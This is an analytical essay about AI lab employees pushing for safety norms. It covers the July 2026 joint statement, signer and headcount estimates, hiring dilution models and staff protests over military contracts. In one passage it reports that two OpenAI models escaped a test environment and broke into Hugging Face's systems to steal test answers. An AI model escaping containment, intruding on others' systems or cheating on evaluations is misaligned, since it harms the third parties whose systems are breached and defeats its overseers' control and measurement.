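Nanda was more sympathetic to changing a lab's culture from within. He suggested writing an internal memo and sharing it widely, or posting well-founded examples of alarming AI behaviour where many colleagues would see them. Soares agreed that this might be even better for researchers without a public profile. He still wanted well-known researchers to mention their views whenever they gave interviews, because their cheerful talk about technical progress could leave listeners thinking the scientists had things under control.

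Soares thought the silence kept policymakers from learning how worried the researchers were. Nanda replied that many safety researchers actually oppose a ban, so even if half of a lab's safety staff publicly supported one, outsiders would see a divided group. If Nanda was right, a dozen insiders speaking out would have revealed less hidden agreement than Soares hoped.

Other participants gave evidence for each side. A researcher who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly, which persisted at OpenAI even when they hardly minded the prospect of leaving the company. An Anthropic employee, by contrast, often expressed such views at work and found that doing so had few negative consequences. The same employee came close to stating a high personal threshold. They said they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt as they did,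 but they didn't believe that was the case.

Support also depended heavily on the wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it from killing everyone seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Many readers approved. Nanda called the sentence obviously reasonable but added that someone who opposed any government ban could agree with it. One OpenAI employee rejected a pause but would happily have supported banning dangerous forms of superintelligence in advance.

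### More than 1,100 names at once

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI's abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no good means of slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

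The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the signatory list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 (just under a quarter) anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 worked elsewhere.

Many of the industry's most senior people signed, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the smaller lab Thinking Machines. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the one conspicuous absence was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

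Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research on AI systems that help build their successors pointed to the same need. OpenAI said it believed AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The list grew to 1,224 names within about a day, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,300 by early September. The list grew by roughly 15% in six weeks. If thousands of employees had been waiting only to see a thousand colleagues sign, it should have grown much faster once it was public. But the statement had circulated inside the companies beforehand, so much of any chain reaction may have happened before the launch. Some who never signed may have disagreed with the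 statement, and others may have thought it already had enough names.

Publishing the names together meant that no signer in July had to be the only name on the public list. Lab insiders had gone public before, and Axios' *AI+* (2026) described a wave of warnings and resignations that February, but each of those people had to stand out from their colleagues. With a joint list, someone who would speak out only if several hundred others did could sign comfortably.

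Soares thought the signers had reached their numbers by using soft wording. According to thezvi, he went through the text clause by clause and called it decent by the standards of 2024. He thought the opening line, which describes a much better future as possible but not guaranteed, was a strange way to describe experts' disagreement over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2% to 20% or more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

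He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because readers might take it to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while some signers meant machines that could replace humanity. The signers wanted time for measures including better security and oversight, which he thought would be useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have preferred them to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. But he praised their openness about automated research and thanked the organizers.

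Thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording. He argued that the word "stop" would have driven away many signers, whereas a request to prepare for a slowdown could attract people who thought a slowdown was premature or doubted they would ever need one. In Granovetter's terms, the softer text lowered people's thresholds for signing, but it also made each signature less informative.

### What the signatures can and cannot show

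The list had more than 20 times as many names as the 50 Nanda had mentioned the year before. However, he had been talking about a call to stop, and the signers asked for much less. Nanda also signed. He said that changing AI's pace might prove necessary and would take preparation, so having the option was obviously good. He also welcomed the consensus across the labs.

In their comments, the signers disagreed widely about anything stronger. Gao wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but considered it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More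 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. The total number of signers doesn't show how many would have signed a call for a pause.

Most signers also did not have to defy their employers. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, and the request was addressed to Washington, not to her own managers. The list is therefore a poor guide to how many employees would oppose a launch their managers wanted, especially since the signers were a small share of each company's staff.

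The senior names may have mattered more than the total number of signatures. Many people probably wait for a particular person they respect to sign, rather than for a certain number of people. The saved list does not show who signed first, because it puts prominent people near the top. Junior staff may have signed because their leaders had made it safe, or leaders may have signed after learning how many of their staff intended to.

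A recent incident makes it even harder to tell whether signers had privately worried for years or had only recently become worried. About a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about building more powerful models safely.

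Still, the statement probably created some common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave that as a reason for signing it. Before July, an engineer who wanted the world to be able to slow AI down could only guess how many of her colleagues agreed. Afterwards she could look up their names, and she knew they could look up hers. If she proposed in a meeting that her lab help design a mechanism for slowing AI down, she would no longer sound eccentric. She could point to far less support if she proposed postponing the next model.

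The 267 anonymous signers helped her less. They added to the total, but she could not turn to them as allies because she did not know who they were. Some may have wanted privacy. Others may have feared the consequences of being named, even though senior people at their companies had signed. If so, this suggests that their beliefs about what colleagues thought were not the main thing stopping them from giving their names.

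### Doubts that staff still voice in private

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. Two Anthropic team leads publicly agreed with parts of what he said while keeping their jobs. One, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern about extinction rises with seniority.

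This looks like one person's act making the next one easier, but Coxon may not have changed Hubinger's behaviour, since Hubinger already had a reputation for saying such things openly. Coxon's post got over 150 million views in two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised him for offering no documents or specific incidents that anyone could act on. But she thought this could also help, because other researchers might find it easier to speak if they didn't feel they had to prove wrongdoing.

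Nolan reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race to get there first. If so, revealing hidden worry might do little at Anthropic, where people already know their colleagues are worried. They would be holding back because they believe a less careful company would take the lead if Anthropic slowed down.

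By November, more specific doubts had surfaced. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that those executives would put profit ahead of safety.

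These doubts concern the norms that cost a company money, such as delaying a launch or holding back a dangerous model. But two dozen sources can't establish how common a view is among thousands of employees, and people who talk to reporters are likely more worried than average. Both companies responded that they were already acting. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security.

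A lab could measure how much its employees underestimate their colleagues' support for safety by copying the first half of the Riyadh experiment. It would ask employees anonymously whether they would support delaying a launch on the safety team's advice, and what share of their colleagues they think would say yes. If the true share were much higher than the guesses, publishing the result might sway more people than a committed minority could. If employees had guessed correctly and still kept quiet, the lab would know that they were afraid of something other than being alone in their view.

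## How large the minority in AI labs is, and how hiring changes it

People who might push for stricter safety norms make up about 1% to 12% of staff in AI labs, depending on who is counted. The lowest figures are for people with full-time safety jobs, and the highest are for people who signed the July 2026 statement asking for ways to slow AI development. Neither group is the same as a committed minority. The labs are also hiring so fast that a share measured in spring can be badly out of date by autumn.

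### People with safety jobs

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives what she calls a rough estimate of how many people at AI companies work on safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

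The number of safety staff varies greatly between companies. Mentat puts it at about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. It is also unclear which jobs Olson included. A researcher studying whether models deceive people and a moderator dealing with abusive users could both say they work on safety, but only the researcher's work is likely to have much to do with catastrophic risk.

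The total headcount is just as uncertain. A July estimate based on LinkedIn profiles put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI staff at 26,259 people, even without xAI. The same 373 people would be 1.4% of that. Most of the gap between the March and July totals probably comes from different ways of counting, though the companies also grew in that time.

A count of safety staff also doesn't measure how many employees are committed. An employee may test models for dangerous abilities because her manager assigned her to it, and accept whatever launch date the company picks. An engineer on a product team who insists on thorough testing isn't counted.

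### People who signed the July statement

On the evening of 28 July 2026, Andrew Trask searched the statement's website for the names of three companies and compared the results with LinkedIn headcounts. His figures, which thezvi reprinted, were 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The combined figure was 4%.

LinkedIn seems to overstate how many people work at these companies. It showed 5,567 at Anthropic in July, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing, gives about 5,300 for the end of September, after two more months of hiring. The filing also gives roughly 940 for the end of 2024. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate between those dates, it had about 4,500 employees when Trask counted, and about 12% of them had signed.

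OpenAI's figure needs a bigger correction. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that the company planned in March to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, but that LinkedIn already showed 10,473 in July. If OpenAI was hiring on schedule, it had about 6,000 employees in July, and about 6% of them had signed. This estimate is rougher than the one for Anthropic because it relies on a hiring plan.

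No similar correction is possible for Google DeepMind, because the saved list in *Pacing the Frontier* gives most of these signers' employer only as Google, and they include a security executive at Google Cloud. Trask compared all of them with a headcount of 10,219. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so its signers were less than 0.2% of the company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, warns that even a correct count for DeepMind would not be comparable with one for OpenAI, because many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind.

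| Company | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Trask's share | Better headcount for July | Recalculated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | About 4,500 | About 12% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | About 6,000 | About 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 from all of Google | 10,219 | 1.9% | Unknown | Unknown |

The signers were not a random sample of staff. Thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and some junior employees may not have been invited. Still, support for the statement extended beyond the safety teams. The signers include a recruiter and a public-sector salesperson at Anthropic, and several OpenAI engineers who work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

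Signing is weak evidence of commitment, because the statement's demands were modest and many signers' employers endorsed it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed and wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they were harder to find. He could sincerely worry about such improvements and still keep looking for them. If one in five of Anthropic's signers would keep to a stricter testing practice whatever their colleagues did, the committed minority there would be about 110 people, or 2.4% of the staff in July.

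### Published research and private worry

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke used a Google language model to classify each one, by its title, as safety work or not. The share of safety work had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and apparently risen slightly at DeepMind. The margins of error for the three labs overlapped or nearly did, so it is unclear which lab had the highest share.

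Even the trends may reflect publishing habits more than research. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched. Another said that labs keep secret most of their work on improving their leading models, while DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to those models. A lab could therefore double its secret research without changing the share that Finke measured.

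Surveys measure worry more directly. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% for a question specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. The survey is four years old and covered researchers in general, not lab employees. Even so, it suggests that serious worry is much more common than safety jobs or signatures.

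But two researchers who both put the risk at 10% may act in opposite ways. One might ask for longer tests before every launch, while the other might conclude that a careful lab should move quickly to stay ahead of careless ones. Only the first would belong to a committed minority for stricter testing.

Behavior would be better evidence than opinions or job titles. If a team under deadline pressure stopped running an optional safety test, a manager could note who kept running it. Those people would fit the definition of a committed minority, at least for that test.

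### How recruits dilute a minority

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 (20%) are committed to a stricter testing practice. The lab doubles in size every year, 5% of its recruits are committed, and nobody leaves. After one year it has 250 committed people among 2,000, or 12.5%. After two years it has 350 among 4,000, or 8.75%. The committed share has fallen by more than half even though the number of committed people has grown by three-quarters.

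To include departures, let c be the committed share now, h the committed share among recruits, and g next year's headcount divided by this year's. Let d be the share of all staff who leave during the year, and k the share of committed staff who leave. For every present employee, the lab must hire g − 1 people to grow and another d to replace those who leave. Then

committed share next year = (c(1 − k) + h(g − 1 + d)) / g

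If nobody leaves, this simplifies to

committed share next year = h + (c − h) / g

So the lab's committed share moves toward that of its recruits, and the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of g each year. In the example, the gap is 15 percentage points at the start, 7.5 after one year and 3.75 after two. The table shows how the committed share changes in a lab that starts at 20%.

| Growth in staff each year | Committed share of recruits | All staff who leave each year | Committed staff who leave each year | Committed after one year | Committed after two years |
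|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Doubling | 5% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Doubling | 5% | 10% | 10% | 11.8% | 8.0% |
| Doubling | 5% | 10% | 20% | 10.8% | 7.1% |
| 2.7 times | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Doubling | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

When a lab doubles in size every year, departures affect the committed share of staff much less than recruitment does. If committed people leave twice as fast as everyone else, their share after one year is one percentage point lower than if everyone left at the same rate. Raising the committed share of recruits from 5% to 20% increases their share of staff by 7.5 points.

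The formula has no term for persuasion, and recruits may be easier to persuade than long-serving staff. A graduate in her first job remembers few examples of normal practice, so a handful of careful colleagues could set her habits within weeks. This works best if newcomers join an established team one at a time, because if half a team arrives in the same month, the newcomers will mostly see one another's habits.

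### How fast the labs are growing

Anthropic has grown faster than the lab in the example. Its filing implies that its staff multiplied by about 2.7 each year between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Even if all 940 original employees had been committed and stayed, they would have been just under 18% of the staff by then. That is below the best-response model's tipping point of 24.2%, so a committed minority large enough to reach it would have to include recruits or people who changed their minds.

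EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has worked there for about nine months. The estimate is plausible because steady growth at that rate would give a median of about eight and a half months even if nobody left. If it is right, about half of the staff have not yet seen a full year of launches.

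A lab can choose to grow more slowly. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in under a year and then slowed its hiring to maintain quality. The later headcounts show that the slowdown did not last.

No public figures show what share of recruits are committed to stricter safety norms, but job advertisements give some idea of who is joining. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so these shares are only a rough guide to the mix of recruits.

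If 30% of research recruits and 2% of other recruits were committed (both figures are invented), the committed share of all recruits would be 5.4% with Anthropic's mix of roles and 4.0% with OpenAI's. The 5% in the example is therefore reasonable if commitment is found mostly among researchers.

Hiring 1,000 salespeople would sharply reduce the committed minority's share of a lab's staff, but it wouldn't change who attends a research team's meetings, because most of the recruits would join sales teams. The minority's influence over how researchers test models may therefore fall much less than its share of staff. It could still lose influence over launch dates, because more of its colleagues would have customers waiting for the product.

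Recruits are also becoming more experienced. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring as AI took over more of the work. The share fell from 27% at the start of 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to an article about the study on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). Experienced engineers bring habits from previous employers, so a committed minority may need longer to win them over than to win over graduates.

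Wilmers and colleagues also report that, by August 2026, AI agents working with Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An engineer who spends much of her week reviewing agents' output may learn what is normal from the agents as well as from her colleagues. If so, a few committed people could have a disproportionate influence by writing the agents' standing instructions on testing.

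### Who leaves, and where they go

The talent report *#2 AI Labs* found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% leave Anthropic each year, 12% leave DeepMind and 18% leave OpenAI. These figures cover all kinds of staff, so they don't show whether people worried about safety leave faster than their colleagues.

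The known departures of safety staff are few but prominent. Future Humanism describes a week in which several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. Two co-founders and at least five other employees of xAI also announced that week that they were leaving, though not necessarily because of safety. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. This was not a safety job in the usual sense, so a count of safety staff would probably have missed him both before and after he left.

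Resignations on this scale barely affect the committed share of a large lab's staff. Anthropic gained more than 3,000 employees in the year to September 2026. If a dozen committed people had left, the committed share would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points. Losing one person matters far more in a very small team. If xAI had only two or three safety staff, one resignation would have removed at least a third of them.

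Lazzaro (2024) suggested in Fortune that growing distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping rivals such as Anthropic recruit researchers. According to *#2 AI Labs*, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to one. Many of these engineers may have moved for money or more interesting work, so the ratios alone don't show that safety was the reason.

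Such moves can lower the committed share of staff at one lab and raise it at the other, without changing the total number of committed people. Suppose a lab of 4,000 has 200 committed people, and 50 of them leave for a lab of 1,000 that has 100. The committed share falls from 5% to 3.8% at the first lab and rises from 10% to 14.3% at the second.

### Whether to leave in protest or stay

One argument for leaving in protest, as Coxon did, is that a researcher who thinks a project is reckless should not help build it, even if somebody else will take the job. Resigning also shows colleagues that she is serious enough to give up her salary, and she can then criticise the company without worrying about her position.

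One commenter on Finke's article was harsher, arguing that nothing the labs' safety teams did could prevent human extinction and that the labs would be easier to shut down without those teams. On this view, committed employees do harm by making a dangerous company look responsible. The argument fails if safety staff sometimes stop a dangerous release or find a flaw that others would have missed.

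Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, the two Anthropic team leads who publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning, have stayed at the company. Hubinger said it did not yet have an alignment plan that would make superintelligence reliably do what people intend, and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks said that existing methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both can say this while leading teams that work on the problem. If they resigned, they would lose access to models and colleagues, and their replacements might be less worried about the risks.

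Staying keeps the committed minority larger unless a resignation persuades others. If 5% of recruits are committed, a lab that replaces one committed employee loses 0.95 committed people on average. The resignation would make up for that loss if it persuaded just one uncommitted colleague to become committed. A researcher who leaves quietly is unlikely to do that. It should be easy for someone whose warning reaches millions, but there is no count of how many colleagues Coxon persuaded.

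Staying helps only if the employee goes on objecting. Constant opposition can wear committed people down, as in the model by Niu and colleagues. An employee who has stopped asking for longer tests no longer counts towards the committed share, so her leaving would not reduce it. If she is tired of being the only objector on her team, moving to a team where she has an ally might be better than resigning.

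## How many employees it takes to move management by withholding work

When an employee resigns over safety, her lab loses one worker. If she would be hard to replace, or if many colleagues would leave with her, managers may give in before anyone leaves. They can do so without sharing her view of the risks, as long as they decide that losing these people would be worse for the lab than doing what they ask. The tipping points in the coordination models do not apply here, because nobody's habits or opinions need to change.

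### What a threat to leave is worth

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) borrows a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the ability to impose losses on the other side if the two sides fail to agree, while avoiding or absorbing losses oneself.

A rough formula shows how this differs from counting heads. Suppose n employees say they will leave unless management grants a demand. Let K be what the demand would cost the company, L what the company would lose with each departure, and q the chance, in the managers' eyes, that each employee means it. By refusing, the managers expect to lose nqL, so conceding is cheaper when

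n > K / (qL)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Cost of the demand | Who threatens to leave | Cost of losing each one | Chance that each would go | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Engineers the lab can replace | $1 million | 10% | 500 |
| $50 million | Engineers the lab can replace | $1 million | 50% | 100 |
| $50 million | Researchers with rare skills | $20 million | 50% | 5 |
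| $5 billion | Researchers with rare skills | $20 million | 50% | 500 |

The same group of employees could get a lab to publish its test results but fail to make it hold back a finished model, because holding back the model would cost the lab far more.

The formula leaves out some things that managers would consider. If one of the ten people who understand a training system leaves, the other nine can cover for her, but if all ten leave, training stops. Bad publicity makes rejecting employees' demands more damaging to the company, even when nobody leaves. Managers may also refuse a small concession if they expect it to invite further demands.

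Belfield examined five conditions that affect workers' bargaining power and thought four favoured AI workers. Their employers sold services that needed constant maintenance, often to a public whose opinion mattered. Replacements were hard to find, demand for AI skills exceeded supply, and the workers seemed willing to act together. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The exception was the structure of bargaining, because few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield also warned that universities were training more AI specialists, which would weaken the workers' position unless demand kept pace.

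A small group can win when its demand is easy to meet. In April 2018, 50 AI researchers pledged to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on autonomous weapons. The researchers did not work at KAIST, and they gave up little by withholding only future collaboration.

### Why the 3.5% rule does not transfer to a company

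Protest organisers often cite a different number, 3.5%. It comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in which no government had survived a campaign whose largest event drew at least that share of the population. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) points out that these campaigns were trying to replace regimes.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) calls the figure a description of past movements and warns that reaching it does not guarantee success. In Bahrain, a movement that began in 2011 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks that momentum, organisation and leadership are probably as important as size, and that movements often need them to grow so large.

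The 3.5% also counts only the people who turned out. Chenoweth, quoted by the Commons Library, explains that a movement usually has much wider support among people who stay at home. So the figure doesn't show how many people a movement has to convince. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* sympathetically criticizes Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that adopted the rule although its aims differed from those of the campaigns the rule was based on.

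A lab differs even more from those campaigns because it can hire new staff, while a government can't recruit a new population. In a lab of 4,000 employees, 3.5% is 140 people. The lab could probably replace 140 salespeople within months, but losing the 140 people who train its largest models might force it to stop work on the next one.

### Project Maven

In March 2018, news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By April, according to Belfield, 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the eventual number at roughly 4,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so the signers made up between 3.5% and 4.7% of its workforce. The lower figure matches Chenoweth's only by coincidence. About a dozen people resigned.

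In June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of the principles and partly, it said, because it lacked some required certifications.

Giving up Maven cost Google little money. The company told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, still only about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. Google was also competing hard for AI researchers, and the resignations showed that at least some of the signers were willing to quit.

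Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. By then Palantir, a defence software company, had taken over work on Maven. A concession that managers make under threat is more fragile than a convention, because they can withdraw it when they no longer fear the threat.

Google's managers had also made another protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, said in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

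Still, one effect of the protest outlasted the pledge. Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after its employees protested, according to a March 2026 *New York Times* report cited in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

### When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, between 700 and 740 of roughly 770 employees (91% to 96%) had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within a week and still runs the company three years later. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

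The threat was about as strong as such a threat can be, because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so the directors had good reason to believe they would leave. The employees also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Because almost everyone signed, the case doesn't show how few people would have been enough. Half the staff might have succeeded too. Some of the later signers may have joined only because so many colleagues already had, like the people with high thresholds in Granovetter's crowd.

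In this case, the directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and their duty was to the company's mission, not to its investors. But they could not make people work for a different leader. A committed minority seeking stronger safety norms could persuade a lab's board and still lose if most of the staff side with the executives.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight.

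Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the open letter had just over 200 signers on 27 February. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI by the next day. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly 1,000. If the split between the companies stayed the same, about 860 signers worked at Google and 140 at OpenAI. That would be less than 0.5% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees, and about 3% of OpenAI's if it had around 4,500.

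The signers asked their leaders to act but did not threaten to resign. Some also withheld their names from the public, so managers could not tell who might leave.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main terms. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. OpenAI keeps full control of its safety systems. On 2 March the company added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased personal data. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

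Staff pressure may have helped bring about those changes, but it was not the only pressure. Nolan reports that customers were boycotting ChatGPT and that Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had also lost Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. The Intercept (2026) was sceptical of the contract because the public had no proof that its limits would hold.

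Google held out for two more months. In late April, more than 600 employees signed a second letter, this time asking the company to reject all classified work. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google signed its contract the same day. The contract says the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts consider that wording unenforceable. Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models, and it must adjust their safety filters on request. By early May, about 1,000 people had signed the second letter, but the contract remained in place.

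Both companies did what the signers had asked them not to do. OpenAI, where signers were a larger share of the staff, accepted tighter limits than Google. But it also faced more public anger, so the difference may have had little to do with the number of signatures.

Google had far more to lose by refusing the Pentagon in 2026 than in 2018. It would have had to give up all classified AI work rather than one small contract, and it might have faced the same kind of retaliation as Anthropic. It would also have been nearly alone in refusing. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, including Google, that agreed to supply AI for classified networks. Even if 4% of Google's employees had signed again, they might well have lost.

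### One chief scientist instead of 100 engineers

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to put pressure on Google through employees who were hard to replace. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might listen if ten of these people were ready to leave. Perhaps one would be enough if it were Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who helped to lead its Gemini models and had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

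About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to act, and several senior employees signalled that they would back him if he confronted the chief executive. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal of alternative contract terms Google could offer the Pentagon. Dean did sign a court brief in support of Anthropic. According to the *New York Times*, the Google researchers who signed it added to Pentagon officials' doubts about the company.

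But Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave over Google's own contract, and doubted that he had, because the final terms contained no binding limits. Turner resigned after Google signed. Dean had also left by early August, though nothing public connects his departure with the contract. If he did leave over the contract, he left too late to affect Google's decision, which an earlier threat to leave might have changed.

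Refusing its staff's demands did Google some harm. In August, Fortune (2026) described high-profile departures and the public fight over defence contracts as part of a difficult year for DeepMind. Managers either underestimated this harm or thought the contract was worth it.

### Dismissals and a union

Managers can also make protest riskier for employees. In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes this $1.2 billion contract, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. A company with about 180,000 employees could easily absorb that loss, and the dismissals showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for a similar protest.

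Staff at DeepMind's London office are trying to form a union, which would make it harder for managers to single people out. Two unions applied to a British government body for a ballot in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The organisers want employees to be able to refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on projects such as technology that lets armies automate killing. That would allow them to withhold work without giving up their jobs.

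Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 people and needs more votes in favour than against. If half of them voted, 301 votes would be enough, or just over 25% of those represented. This share follows from a voting rule and is unrelated to the tipping point in the naming experiment. Even a union might not get a say over military work, because DeepMind's legal position is that employees can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

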